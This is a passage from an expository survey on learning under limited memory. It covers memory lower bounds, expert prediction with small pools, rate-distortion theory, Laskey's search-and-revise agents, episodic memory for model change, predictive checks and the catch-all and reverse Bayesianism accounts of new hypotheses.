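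The memory needed to store the exact posterior peaks about halfway through learning. At the start, all subsets are equally probable, so there is nothing to store. Each independent equation rules out half the remaining candidates, so after k equations the posterior is uniform over $2^{n-k}$ subsets. To record which ones, the agent can rearrange the k equations so that each contains a switch that appears in no other. For each equation, it then stores the coefficients of the remaining n − k switches and the answer, which takes about k(n − k + 1) bits in total. With 100 switches, the agent needs about 2,550 bits after 50 equations, although the subset it finally identifies takes only 100.

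A cleverer code can't reduce the memory needed by much. Halfway through, there are roughly $2^{n^2/4}$ possible posteriors, and any two of them give different forecasts for some setting of the switches, so an exact Bayesian needs a separate memory state for each. A count of heads works as a summary of coin tosses because many different records lead to the same posterior. With the switches, two different records rarely lead to the same posterior until the agent is close to the answer.

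Raz's theorem also rules out approximate summaries. If each memory state stores a set of equations, the agent can reach a particular state with n/5 equations only by moving closer to those equations n/5 times. Each random observation does this with exponentially small probability, so the chance of ever reaching that state is about $2^{-cn^2}$ for some constant c. The agent therefore needs around $2^{cn^2}$ such states, or about $cn^2$ bits of memory, to have a fair chance of reaching at least one. The hard part of the proof is showing that a memory of this kind can simulate every other kind.

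Most real dependencies involve only a few variables, and parities that small can be learned with little memory. If the agent knows that exactly two of 100 switches are connected, it can test the 4,950 pairs one after another. Ruling out a wrong pair takes two observations on average, so about 10,000 observations are enough, with hardly any memory. But the problem becomes hard again even if the number of connected switches grows only slowly with the total number, n. Berg and colleagues report a result by Kol and others for a learner that knows how many switches are connected. Once that number grows faster than $\log n/\log\log n$, the learner needs either memory that grows faster than n or more observations than any fixed power of n.

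### Keeping score of too many models

An agent may not need to find the true model if it can forecast about as well as the best model it has. Learning theorists study this problem as *prediction with expert advice*, where the experts here are the agent's models. In each of T rounds, the agent follows one of n experts and then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. The standard method gives each expert a weight and follows an expert with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − ε × that expert's loss, where ε is a small constant. Its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log n}$, but it has to store n weights.

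Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues proved in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) that an agent choosing among $n$ models over $T$ rounds needs memory of order $n/(\delta^2T)$ to keep its regret per round down to $\delta$, even if the rounds are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent with memory $S$ therefore has a total regret of at least order $\sqrt{nT/S}$. With a million models, 100 million rounds and room for ten thousand numbers, this minimum is about 100,000, or 0.001 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound applies only when the best model makes a fair number of mistakes. If it makes none, the agent can go through the models in small groups and drop each model at its first error.

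Later algorithms come close to this limit. Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, gave the first one that works for any sequence of losses fixed in advance. It divides time into periods, adds a few randomly chosen models to a small pool at the start of each, and runs the standard method on the pool. It drops a model only if an older one in the pool has done almost as well or better since the newer one joined. If it instead dropped the models with the worst average, lucky newcomers could push out a reliably good model.

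The method works even though the best model is usually not in the pool. If the agent added the best model at the start of some period, an older model might later push it out. In that case, the older model does nearly as well in the meantime, and the agent already has it. In periods where nothing would push the best model out, the agent needs to draw it only once. The probability of drawing it is at least about 1/n per period, so the agent is unlikely to go through many more than n such periods without doing so. The agent does not need to identify the best model, which would take memory proportional to n even if done approximately.

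For a fixed number of models and memory of order $\sqrt{n}$, the regret of Peng and Zhang's algorithm grows as $T^{4/5}$. *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts* (2023) reduces this to about $T^{2/3}$, and Peng and Rubinstein's *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) reduces it to about $T^{1/2}$, matching the $\sqrt{nT/S}$ limit up to logarithmic factors. Peng and Rubinstein also show that if the losses can depend on the agent's earlier choices, as in a game against an opponent, memory of about $\sqrt{n}$ is necessary and sufficient for the regret per round to vanish. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) still presents their algorithm as the culmination of this line of work.

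Vanishing regret is consistent with Hellman and Cover's result because these algorithms use memory that grows with the logarithm of T, enough for a clock and running totals. Suppose the two experts are "always heads" and "always tails", and the coin is the 60/40 one. An agent with only ten states will follow the wrong expert at least 2.5% of the time on average. Each time raises its expected loss by 0.2, so its regret is at least 0.005 per toss, however many tosses it sees.

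The pool is the method in this literature closest to what an inventive agent needs. It holds a few models, keeps drawing new ones, and scores each only on data that arrive after it joins. But it draws them blindly from a list, and the limit $\sqrt{nT/S}$ is less than T only if S × T is greater than n. If n is $10^{300}$, roughly the number of descriptions that fit into 1,000 bits, no agent can meet that condition. A small pool is workable only if good candidates turn up reasonably often, so its success depends mostly on how the agent proposes them. The theorems also ignore the resources needed to produce the experts' advice, whereas an agent needs memory for any information its models must keep.

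### Choosing what to forget

If an agent has to lose something, it can at least choose what. *Rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory that Claude Shannon founded, treats this as an optimisation problem. Let x be what the agent knows, u what it stores, and d(x, u) the loss from having only u. For a limit of R bits, the smallest possible expected loss is

$$D(R) = \min_{P(u\mid x)} E[d(x,u)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;U) \le R$$

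where the mutual information I(X; U) is the average number of bits that u reveals about x.

The best choice is often to keep an approximate version of everything. Suppose an agent has learned a long list of unrelated yes-or-no facts and has half a bit of memory for each. If it stores half the facts and guesses the rest, it will get 25% of the list wrong. The theoretical minimum is 11%, and codes that make each stored bit depend on many facts can come close to it.

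For a forecaster, the natural loss is the extra log loss from using the memory in place of the full past. On average this equals

$$I(\text{past};\text{next observation}) - I(\text{memory};\text{next observation})$$

so the agent should store whatever carries the most information about what comes next. Information theorists call this the *information bottleneck*.

The calculation gives only a lower limit, because it assumes the agent can choose its summary with the whole past in view. A real agent has to build each summary from the previous one. Suppose each toss matches the toss two places before it 90% of the time, regardless of the toss in between. To forecast the next toss, the agent needs only one bit, the second-to-last toss. But it must also keep the last toss to forecast the one after that, so one bit of memory is not enough. Berg and colleagues think that progress on memory limits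 depends on better ways to account for this constraint.

The amount of accuracy lost by updating step by step varies widely. Berg and colleagues report that Hellman studied how well an agent with an S-state memory can estimate the mean of a Gaussian. The agent's error can get arbitrarily close to that of someone who knows the true mean but has to round it to one of S values. To achieve this, the agent ignores all but the most extreme readings, which almost always point in the right direction, but it may have to wait a very long time for them.

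A single coin toss gives little information about the coin's bias. Leighton and Rivest proved that a machine with S states can't estimate the bias with a squared error below order $1/S$, whereas rounding alone would allow an error of order $1/S^2$. A simple machine achieves order $1/S$ by storing only the number of heads in an imaginary window of S − 1 tosses. It updates this number as if each new toss replaced a randomly chosen toss in the window. With 1,024 states, or 10 bits, the typical error for a fair coin is 0.016, so even after a billion tosses the agent's estimate is only as accurate as one based on 1,023 tosses.

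Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load*, apply rate-distortion theory to an agent that learns by acting. They limit how many bits about its environment the agent tries to learn, and choose the target that yields the most reward within that limit:

$$\max_{P(a\mid \text{environment})} E[\text{utility}(a,\text{environment})] \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(\text{environment};a) \le R$$

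Suppose one of 1,000 slot machines pays best, and the agent has no idea which. Identifying it takes about 10 bits. If the agent accepts a random machine from the best 100, it needs only 3.3 bits and can stop exploring much sooner. Lowering the target this way is sensible when time is short, but it doesn't limit what the agent stores, because the agent still updates a full posterior over environments by Bayes' rule. An agent with M bits of memory would have to compress that posterior too.

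### Limits on learning, not on invention

In all these problems, the agent is given the class of models in advance, whether it is two coins, the subsets of n switches or a list of experts. The theorems bound how well an agent can choose within that class, but they don't cover an agent that adds models to it.

Most of these results also put no limit on computation. In Hellman and Cover's setting and in Raz's, the rule that picks the next state can be any function, however hard it is to compute. This makes the lower limits stronger, since they hold even for an agent with unlimited computation, but an agent with a fixed amount of computation per step may do considerably worse.

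Berg and colleagues know of no non-trivial problem for which anyone has worked out the full trade-off between memory and number of observations, and they single out linear regression as poorly understood. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), large gaps also remain between the known upper and lower bounds for standard classes such as decision trees. Results for worst-case data can overstate how much memory is needed for other data. Estimating the entropy of an arbitrary sequence to within a fraction ε takes memory of roughly order $1/\varepsilon^2$, but for independent draws from a fixed distribution over k symbols, memory of order $\log(k/\varepsilon)$ is enough.

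Rate-distortion theory comes closest to specifying what an agent should remember, but it requires a joint distribution over past and future, which the agent can get only from the models it already has. If its only models of a coin are "fair" and "weighted", it will calculate that forgetting the order of the tosses won't make its predictions any worse, even when the coin alternates between heads and tails.

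## How can a learner change its model after discarding the data?

A learner with little memory usually keeps a summary that suits its current model and discards the observations. If it later thinks of a better model, it no longer has the observations it needs to test that model.

The readings −2, −2, 2, 2 and the readings −2.83, 0, 0, 2.83 both have a count of 4, a sum of 0 and, apart from rounding, a sum of squares of 16. Suppose the learner has been using a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4, for which these totals are sufficient. It now considers a model in which each reading is equally likely to come from either of two Gaussians, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

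| Readings | Density under one Gaussian | Density under two Gaussians | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, 2, 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻² | 118 to 1 for two |
| −2.83, 0, 0, 2.83 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 290,000 to 1 for one |

A learner that has kept only the three totals can't tell which set it saw, so it can't decide whether to switch. Storing the sum of the fourth powers as well would have been enough, since it is 64 for the first set and 128 for the second. But the learner had no reason to store that sum while it was using the single Gaussian.

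### Two models at a time

The agent in Laskey's *The Bounded Bayesian* can hold only two models at once, a current one and an alternate. Laskey calls its basic procedure search and revise. It repeats three steps:

1. The agent forecasts the next observation with the current model alone.
2. It draws an alternate at random from Ω, the set of all models it could consider. The search rule can depend on anything the agent has observed, but it must give every model some chance.
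3. After the observation arrives, the agent multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gives to the whole record so far. It keeps the model with the larger product.

The agent never has to add up the weights of all the models in Ω, because that sum would divide both products equally.

Laskey proves that, with this method, the current model's forecasts converge on those of the correct model with probability 1 if Ω is finite, one of its models is correct, and the search returns to every model infinitely often. An agent whose ideal is the mixture over Ω should therefore expect its own forecasts to approach the mixture's. Requiring Ω to be finite is less restrictive than it sounds, because each member of Ω can be a structure whose parameters the agent estimates from the data.

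The proof divides the probability that another model gives to the record by the probability that the correct model gives to it. When the correct model generates the data, the expected value of this ratio after the next observation equals its present value. A nonnegative quantity with this property must converge. If the limit is above zero, each new observation eventually multiplies the ratio by a number close to 1, so the two models must be making nearly the same forecasts. Models whose ratio converges to zero lose their posterior probability. Since Ω is finite, every posterior is eventually so close to its limit that the leading models stay ahead of the rest. Once the search next draws one of these leading models, the agent never returns to a worse one.

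The search for new models can be very poor. The chance of proposing the correct model could shrink as 1/t, where t is the number of observations, and independent draws would still propose it infinitely often. If the chance shrank as 1/t², the agent would eventually stop proposing the correct model, perhaps before it had enough data to prefer it. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent finds the correct model. If that model comes up once in a million draws, the agent may make bad forecasts for a million observations. Laskey notes that good short-term forecasts require diagnostics that use the current model's performance to suggest new models.

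If the search mostly tries models similar to the current one, the procedure resembles science as Thomas Kuhn described it. The agent makes small corrections for a long time while anomalies accumulate, then abruptly changes its model when the search reaches a very different one that explains them.

The third step is the problem for an agent with limited memory. A newly drawn alternate has no running score, so the agent has to store the whole record, including any variables that some future alternate might use. Laskey doubted that a real agent could do this. The procedure is more realistic if Ω is a population of forecasters who each keep their own score and whom the agent interviews one at a time. But this only moves the memory from the agent to the population, which has to store a score for every model.

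### Forgetting between trials

Laskey's second procedure, search and revise with forgetting, keeps the same alternate model for a trial of k observations. At the end of the trial, the agent multiplies each model's prior by the probability that the model gave to those k observations, and keeps the model with the larger product. It then draws a new alternate and starts another trial. The agent no longer needs data from earlier trials to compare models, but it can still estimate the current model's parameters from everything it has observed since it first picked that model.

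With a fixed k, this agent does not converge on the right forecasts. Laskey analyses the case in which the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The next trial then depends only on the current trial's data and two models. If the agent can get from any such combination of data and models to any other, it spends a fixed share of its time in each, including those in which it has dropped a correct model after an unlucky trial.

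The box of fair and weighted coins shows the size of the effect. Suppose the coin is fair and every trial compares "fair" with "weighted", with equal priors. In a trial of 10 tosses, "weighted" wins if there are at least seven heads, which happens 17% of the time. In a trial of 50 tosses, "weighted" wins if there are at least 34 heads, which happens 0.8% of the time.

With longer trials, the agent also takes longer to replace a bad model. If Ω contains 1,000 models and the search draws them uniformly, it draws a given model about once in 1,000 trials, which is 10,000 tosses with the short trials and 50,000 with the long ones.

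Short trials cause another problem because each one starts again from the same priors. Suppose "fair" has a thousand times the prior of "weighted" and each trial is ten flips. Even ten heads in a row multiply the odds for "weighted" by only 110, so the agent can never switch to it. Laskey's argument that the agent can reach every state leaves out this case. Search and revise with the full record avoids this problem because the evidence eventually outweighs any fixed prior.

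Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them, and conjectures that a suitable schedule would make the forecasts converge. Longer trials need not take much more memory. If both models have summaries of fixed size, the agent can discard each observation after using it to update the odds between them, so the only extra memory it needs is for a counter that grows slowly. Cover's four-state machine with a clock similarly tests for longer and longer runs of heads and tails.

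After forgetting its data, this agent has to wait for new observations, but the delay may matter little if the world is stable and observations are plentiful. If the two-Gaussian model from the opening example is true, each new reading supplies about one bit of evidence for it on average. About ten new readings would usually give odds of around 1,000 to 1, and the four lost readings would hardly matter. In a slowly changing world, forgetting may even help. Laskey points out that an agent without a correct model might do better by following whichever model has predicted well recently. But waiting for new data works poorly when the relevant events are rare.

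### Keeping a few surprising observations

Psychologists distinguish *semantic memory*, which holds general knowledge, from *episodic memory*, which holds particular experiences. *Episodic memory as a prerequisite for online updates of model structure* (Nagy and Orbán, 2016) argues that a learner with limited memory needs episodic memory to change its model.

Their test problem resembles the opening example. Each reading comes from one of k Gaussian clusters with known spread and known proportions, and the learner has to find k and the cluster means. A purely semantic learner updates its beliefs after each reading, then keeps only the summary for its best model. To consider a rival with another cluster, it has to reconstruct the past, and it does so in three steps:

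1. It simulates data sets from its current model's forecasts.
2. It fits the rival to simulated data, choosing the settings that bring the rival's forecasts as close as possible to those of the current model.
3. It adds the latest real reading to each simulated data set and compares the average marginal likelihoods of the two models.

This transfers what the learner already knows to the new model, but simulated data cannot contain a pattern that the old model lacks. In the opening example, each reading simulated from the single Gaussian counts against the two-Gaussian model by 2.9 bits on average, while a real reading of exactly 2 counts in its favour by only 1.7 bits. Data simulated from a model favour that model on average when models are compared by log likelihood, because KL divergence is never negative.

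Nagy and Orbán average the likelihoods themselves, which does not guarantee the same bias, but their learner still got stuck. A single reading rarely justified adding a cluster unless it was an extreme outlier. When it did not, the learner absorbed the reading into the old model and judged the next anomalous reading on its own, so evidence for another cluster never accumulated.

Nagy and Orbán (2017), in *Episodic memory for continual model learning*, gave the learner a small store for raw observations. It keeps a reading $x_t$ if the reading changes its beliefs about the cluster means μ by more than a threshold τ:

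$$D\big(P(\mu\mid x_t,\eta,k)\,\|\,P(\mu\mid \eta,k)\big) > \tau$$

Here η is the learner's summary of the earlier data, and the KL divergence on the left is known as *Bayesian surprise*. The value of τ was chosen by experiment, and its exact value mattered little. Ideally, the learner would keep the readings that most change its beliefs about the number of clusters, but it cannot calculate that change because it does not track the same set of models from one step to the next.

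They generated sets of 12 readings from two or three clusters and estimated how often each type of learner switched to the right number of clusters, using a thousand runs per estimate. The five types were an unconstrained Bayesian learner, a semantic learner, semantic learners that could also store one or two surprising readings, and a learner that stored readings without selecting them. With data from three clusters, storing surprising readings doubled the semantic learner's probability of switching from two clusters to three.

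The choice of which readings to keep mattered because the readings that together justify a switch may not arrive one after another. A window of the last two readings was enough when the data arrived cluster by cluster, but failed in an example where the data arrived in random order. A store of surprising readings can hold one until the next surprising one arrives.

The experiment demonstrates the mechanism well, but two readings out of 12 are a large share of the data. In the opening example, a learner that has the three totals and any two of the four readings can work out the other two exactly. After a thousand readings, two stored ones would reveal little about the rest.

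The semantic learner also discards the rival's score after every reading. Laskey's second agent keeps a rival for a whole trial, so it can accumulate evidence without storing any readings. The experiment did not include a learner of this second kind, so it does not show that episodic memory is necessary. The case for episodic memory is stronger when the learner has not yet thought of the right rival, because it can use stored raw observations to test any model it thinks of later.

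A selective store can mislead the learner too. Suppose the single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 is correct and the learner stores only readings below −4 or above 4. These make up 5% of all readings and form two groups with averages near −4.7 and 4.7. If the learner treated them as a random sample, it would see strong evidence for two clusters, so it has to account for how it selected them. The reported results cover only correct switches, so they do not show how often the learners added a cluster that did not exist.

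### Revising one model piece by piece

*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people learn causal models by revising them piece by piece. The title refers to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared theorists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, replacing one beam at a time while the others keep it afloat. A causal model here is a set of arrows between variables, with no loops. Three variables allow 25 models, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281, so people are unlikely to keep a probability for each.

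In this account, a person keeps one model and the evidence gathered since it last changed. After each new observation, the person reconsiders a few connections one at a time, and may add, remove or reverse an arrow at each. The probabilities of these changes depend on the recent evidence and the rest of the current model. If the model ends up different, the person discards the recent evidence and starts collecting again.

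A learner that starts from its old model keeps some of the information from the data it discarded. Bramley and colleagues compare the model's position among the possible models to a very approximate sufficient statistic. A person who makes only a few small changes stays close to a model that fitted the earlier data. Searching for longer produces a model that fits the recent evidence better but keeps less information from the earlier data.

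The evidence comes from three data sets with 370 people in total. Participants tested simple on-screen devices by fixing some components on or off and watching what the others did. After each test, they drew arrows to show which components they thought affected which others. They did better than chance but worse than an ideal Bayesian, and their successive drawings were much alike. In the four-component problems, people changed an average of 1.7 connections between drawings, while someone who sampled a new model from the exact posterior each time would have changed 2.9. Laziness alone doesn't explain this similarity, because participants had to mark every connection again after each test, with no record of their previous answer.

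In another experiment, participants predicted the outcome of each test before seeing it. Their predictions matched their latest drawing better than they matched an average over all possible models, as expected if people hold only one model. Bramley and colleagues caution that these measurements were noisy and the effects small.

They also fitted several accounts to each person's drawings. The table gives each account's total Bayesian information criterion and the number of people for whom that account was best. The criterion penalises extra parameters, and a lower value means a better fit.

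| Account | What the learner must remember | Total criterion | People fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local revision | One model and the evidence since its last change | 93,381 | 85 |
| Simple endorsement: draw an arrow from whatever was switched on to whatever then lit up | One model | 94,326 | 80 |
| Win-stay, lose-sample: keep the model until a surprise, then draw another from the posterior | One model and all the evidence | 97,643 | 102 |
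| Random local changes | One model | 101,837 | 70 |

An exact Bayesian account was best for only 28 people. Local revision had the best overall score, but more individuals matched win-stay, lose-sample, which requires a complete record. This is limited evidence against local revision because each problem involved only 6 to 12 tests, few enough for some people to remember, and 30 of the participants had a written summary on screen. Some of the people whose changes looked random may also have been revising locally. When Bramley and colleagues simulated learners who followed their local revision account, the fitting procedure often misclassified them as random editors.

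Local revision explains quite well why people often add a false arrow from x to z in a chain where x causes y and y causes z. They add it because switching on x usually activates z. They could rule it out by switching on x while holding y off, but they have a reason to do this only if they have already drawn the arrows through y. The order in which they consider the connections therefore affects what they learn.

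A bounded agent that followed this account would need to limit how much evidence it stores after each change to its model, because that evidence can pile up indefinitely if the model is right and stops changing. Local revision also has no guarantee like Laskey's theorem. If the agent always moves to a more probable model, it can get stuck at one that no single change improves, even though a combination of changes would.

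### The ship and the life raft

*Adaptive compression as a unifying framework for episodic and semantic memory* (Nagy, Orbán and Wu, 2025) combines local revision with an "episodic life raft", a store of surprising experiences. Its example is a person learning to make good coffee with a new pot. The person remembers the grind and the amount of coffee but forgets the water temperature, which seems irrelevant. Then one cup tastes terrible because the water was too cold. The person can't find the cause in their memories of earlier attempts, which don't include the temperature. But if they remember the bad cup in full detail, they can work out what went wrong after a later success with preheated water.

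An agent that applies rate-distortion theory and trusts its current model treats surprising details as noise and discards them first. People, however, tend to remember surprising events especially well. Nagy and colleagues therefore propose that the brain uses its current model to store every experience but keeps more detail about the surprising ones. They say that nobody has yet tested this idea experimentally or worked out how well such partly compressed memories would protect a learner from getting stuck. In *complementary learning systems*, an older and influential theory, episodic memory instead serves to replay old experiences so that new learning does not overwrite them. *GENESIS* (2025), which models how the two kinds of memory interact, lists the surprise-based account among a few proposals that go beyond that theory's standard assumptions.

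If people discard details that their current model treats as irrelevant, the order of their experiences should affect what they learn. Nagy and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to work out how the stripes and spots on a "magic egg" change the length of a stick. One group saw eggs with only one kind of mark before eggs with both, and another group saw them in the reverse order. More people in the first group found the full rule. Many in the second group discovered the effect of stripes once they saw the simpler eggs, but could not use it to make sense of the earlier ones. This fits the idea that they had lost the necessary details, though they may not have thought to reconsider the earlier eggs. The wider evidence on order is mixed, since people do better in some tasks when examples of one kind come together and in others when the kinds alternate.

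### What should the learner store?

The learner can also follow several models at once and keep a separate summary for each. This preserves the evidence exactly for those models, but it does not help with a model the learner has not yet invented. It can also take a lot of memory. Nagy and Orbán argue that keeping a separate posterior for every model generally takes more memory than storing the data.

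However, many models can share one summary of the data. In Bramley and colleagues' four-component devices, each component is either fixed on, fixed off, free and on, or free and off. If the order of the tests does not matter, a table of $4^4 = 256$ counts records everything relevant to all 543 causal models, so the learner can switch among them without losing relevant information. With 20 components, the table would need about $10^{12}$ counts, so the approach works only for small systems or small parts of large ones.

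Raw observations are more flexible, but the best ones to keep depend on the model that the learner will eventually need. Keeping the surprising ones works well when the missing pattern produces readings in unexpected places, but badly for the alternating coin. A learner that assumes independent tosses and is estimating the probability of heads would find no toss after the first few particularly surprising, so it would not store the evidence of alternation. Twenty consecutive tosses would make the pattern obvious, but a window of recent observations failed in Nagy and Orbán's example with randomly ordered clusters, where the window held only two readings. A learner that does not know what kind of model it is missing would do better to divide its store between surprising observations and unbroken stretches of ordinary ones, although no theorem determines how much space each should get.

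## What should happen when none of the current hypotheses fits?

A learner that has kept some raw observations can test a new model on them, but it first needs a sign that its current models are all wrong. Bayes' rule doesn't provide one, because the posterior probabilities of its current hypotheses add up to 1 however badly they all predict. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability a new hypothesis should get.

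### Confidence in a false model

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the agent considers only the two kinds of coin from the earlier box, "fair" and "weighted" (80% heads). If 200 tosses include 140 heads, the odds move from even to about 50,000 to 1 in favour of "weighted", and the agent becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis.

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when no hypothesis on the list is true, the posterior typically concentrates on the one nearest to the truth in KL divergence. For this coin, the divergence is 0.119 bits for "fair" and 0.041 bits for "weighted", so each toss adds an average of 0.078 bits to the log odds in favor of "weighted". The agent would become confident just as quickly if both hypotheses were much further from the truth, as long as the difference between their divergences stayed the same. If two hypotheses are equally near,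 the posterior may never settle, as in the earlier case of a fair coin and the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3.

The nearest hypothesis can still be useful. An agent that uses "weighted" loses only 0.041 bits per toss more than it would if it used the truth. But for the alternating coin, the nearest hypothesis is "fair", and an agent that uses it loses a full bit on every toss. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false may stay wrong forever.

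### Checking forecasts against the data

A *predictive check* compares a feature of the data with the model's prediction for it. If the coin landed heads 80% of the time, a run of 200 tosses would contain 140 heads or fewer less than once in a thousand runs. The agent therefore has good reason to doubt "weighted", even though it is nearly certain that "weighted" is better than "fair". For a model with unknown parameters, the agent can draw parameter values from its posterior, simulate a data set with each draw, and count how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data.

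The result depends on which feature the agent checks. Twenty tosses of the alternating coin contain ten heads, the most probable number for a fair coin. They also contain 19 changes, the maximum possible, which a fair coin would produce on average once in 524,288 sets of 20 tosses. An agent that deletes its data must choose in advance which features to check, even if tracking them takes little memory. Counting changes, for example, requires storing only a counter and the last toss.

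A more general check compares the agent's log loss with the loss its model predicts. The "weighted" model predicts an average loss of 0.72 bits per toss, but its average loss on the 70% coin is 0.92 bits. The agent can track this gap with one running total. The check cannot detect the alternating coin, because the fair-coin model predicts a loss of exactly one bit on every toss and its actual loss is the same.

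Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that checking a model lies outside Bayesian updating. Updating compares hypotheses with one another, while a predictive check compares a single model with the data and needs no alternative. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman's approach owes much to Karl Popper's view that scientists should test their theories severely. The statistician builds a model with Bayesian methods, tries to refute it, and modifies it if it fails. Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

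A Bayesian can reply that improbable data alone are no reason for doubt, since any particular sequence of 20 fair tosses has a probability of about one in a million. The 19 changes raise doubt because some other process would make them far more probable, so the check is an informal comparison with a rival hypothesis that the agent has not written down.

The agent could also write down a broad rival model in advance. One example, from context-tree weighting, is the model in which each toss depends on the previous one with unknown probabilities. Given the first toss of the alternating sequence, this model makes the other 19 about 17,000 times as probable as the fair-coin model does. A rival model also suits an agent that checks its model after every observation, because if the fair-coin model is true, the chance that the rival's likelihood *ever* reaches 1,000 times the fair-coin model's is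 at most 1 in 1,000. An ordinary check with a fixed threshold, repeated after every toss, would eventually reject even a true model.

This seems a good reply on detecting poor fit, though a broad rival reveals only the kinds of pattern it covers. The reply does not answer Gelman and Shalizi's main point. If neither the current models nor the broad rival fits the data, updating cannot help further, and the agent has to come up with another model.

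### Probability for hypotheses nobody has thought of

An agent can prepare for new hypotheses by reserving some probability for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the stated hypotheses is true. Shimony proposed the catch-all in 1970 to let a Bayesian remain open-minded. An agent might give $H_1$ a probability of 0.6, $H_2$ 0.3, and the catch-all the remaining 0.1.

The difficulty comes with the next observation. Bayes' rule needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to the evidence, and the catch-all gives no definite probability to anything. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, write the total probability of the evidence E as

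$$P(E) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i) + \tau\,x(E)$$

where τ is the catch-all's prior and x(E) is its unknown likelihood. Suppose $H_1$ gives the evidence a probability of 0.02 and $H_2$ gives it 0.04. Both products are then 0.012. If x(E) is 0, each hypothesis has a posterior of 0.5. If x(E) is 1, each falls below 0.1 and the catch-all rises above 0.8. The agent can be sure only that $H_1$ and $H_2$ are now equally probable.

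Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limitation. Following Shimony, they don't think it sensible to give the catch-all a definite prior. In one version of their theory, τ and x(E) stay in the formulas as symbols without values. In another, the agent leaves the catch-all out and states every probability on the assumption that one of its explicit hypotheses is true. They recommend that the agent use this version most of the time and bring the catch-all back in when a new hypothesis arrives.

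They find support in a proposal by Richard Morey and others for a "humble" Bayesianism, in which a statistician compares models without believing that any of them is true. The proposal is also a Bayesian answer to Gelman and Shalizi. On this view, odds of 50,000 to 1 for "weighted" mean only that it is much better than "fair". But an agent also has to forecast, and a forecast that assumes its list of hypotheses is complete may be bad.

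### Making room for a newcomer

Now the agent thinks of a third hypothesis, $H_3$, and gives it a probability of 0.04, taken from the catch-all's 0.1. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" a new theory from the catch-all.

| | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.1 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| After, supposing that the catch-all is false | 0.638 | 0.319 | 0.043 | – |

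$H_1$ is twice as probable as $H_2$ in every row. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, defend this as a rule for anyone who becomes aware of new possibilities. For any two incompatible propositions A and B that the agent already considered possible, the ratio of their probabilities should not change:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

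When an agent adds new possibilities, reverse Bayesianism preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, just as Bayes' rule preserves the ratios between those that remain after some are ruled out. The economists Karni and Vierø derive reverse Bayesianism from assumptions about how people's choices change as they become aware of more possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended the theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, which gives economics a counterpart of the catch-all.

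In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In their example, a person wondering which film the local cinema is showing considers only thrillers and comedies, in French or German. Realising that the film might be a drama expands the set of possibilities. Realising that the language might be easy or difficult refines it, because each old possibility splits in two.

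A refinement can easily change the old ratios. Suppose the person at first thinks a thriller and a comedy equally probable. When they then think of language difficulty, they remember that the owner likes easy films, and they give an easy film a probability of 0.8. If 70% of easy films and 20% of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The probability changed without any new observation because the new distinction made the person's knowledge of the owner's taste relevant.

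The philosopher Anna Mahtani published a different kind of counterexample in 2021. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and thinks the singer is either Bob or the landlord, so "a tenant is singing" has the same probability as "Bob is singing". The guest then realises there may be a second tenant. Under the rule, the probabilities of "landlord" and "Bob" must keep the same ratio, and so must those of "landlord" and "a tenant". "Bob" and "a tenant" must therefore remain equally probable, so the probability that the second tenant is singing must be zero.

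Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from Mahtani's cases that an agent whose awareness grows first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its probabilities to the new set. A rule for the second stage therefore needs a theory of the first. In the example of the flat, the guest would first have to recognise that "a tenant is singing" now covers more possibilities than it did before.

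Mahtani's problem matters less for an agent whose hypotheses are complete probabilistic models. For example, "the tosses are independent and heads has a probability of 0.8" gives any particular sequence of tosses a probability that doesn't change when other hypotheses are added. Steele and Stefánsson themselves find the rule of keeping the ratios fixed compelling under the assumptions that its advocates make. The rule therefore seems a reasonable default for such an agent, although the agent may have reason to change the ratios if the new hypothesis reminds it of relevant knowledge it had forgotten.

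### Evidence that came before the hypothesis

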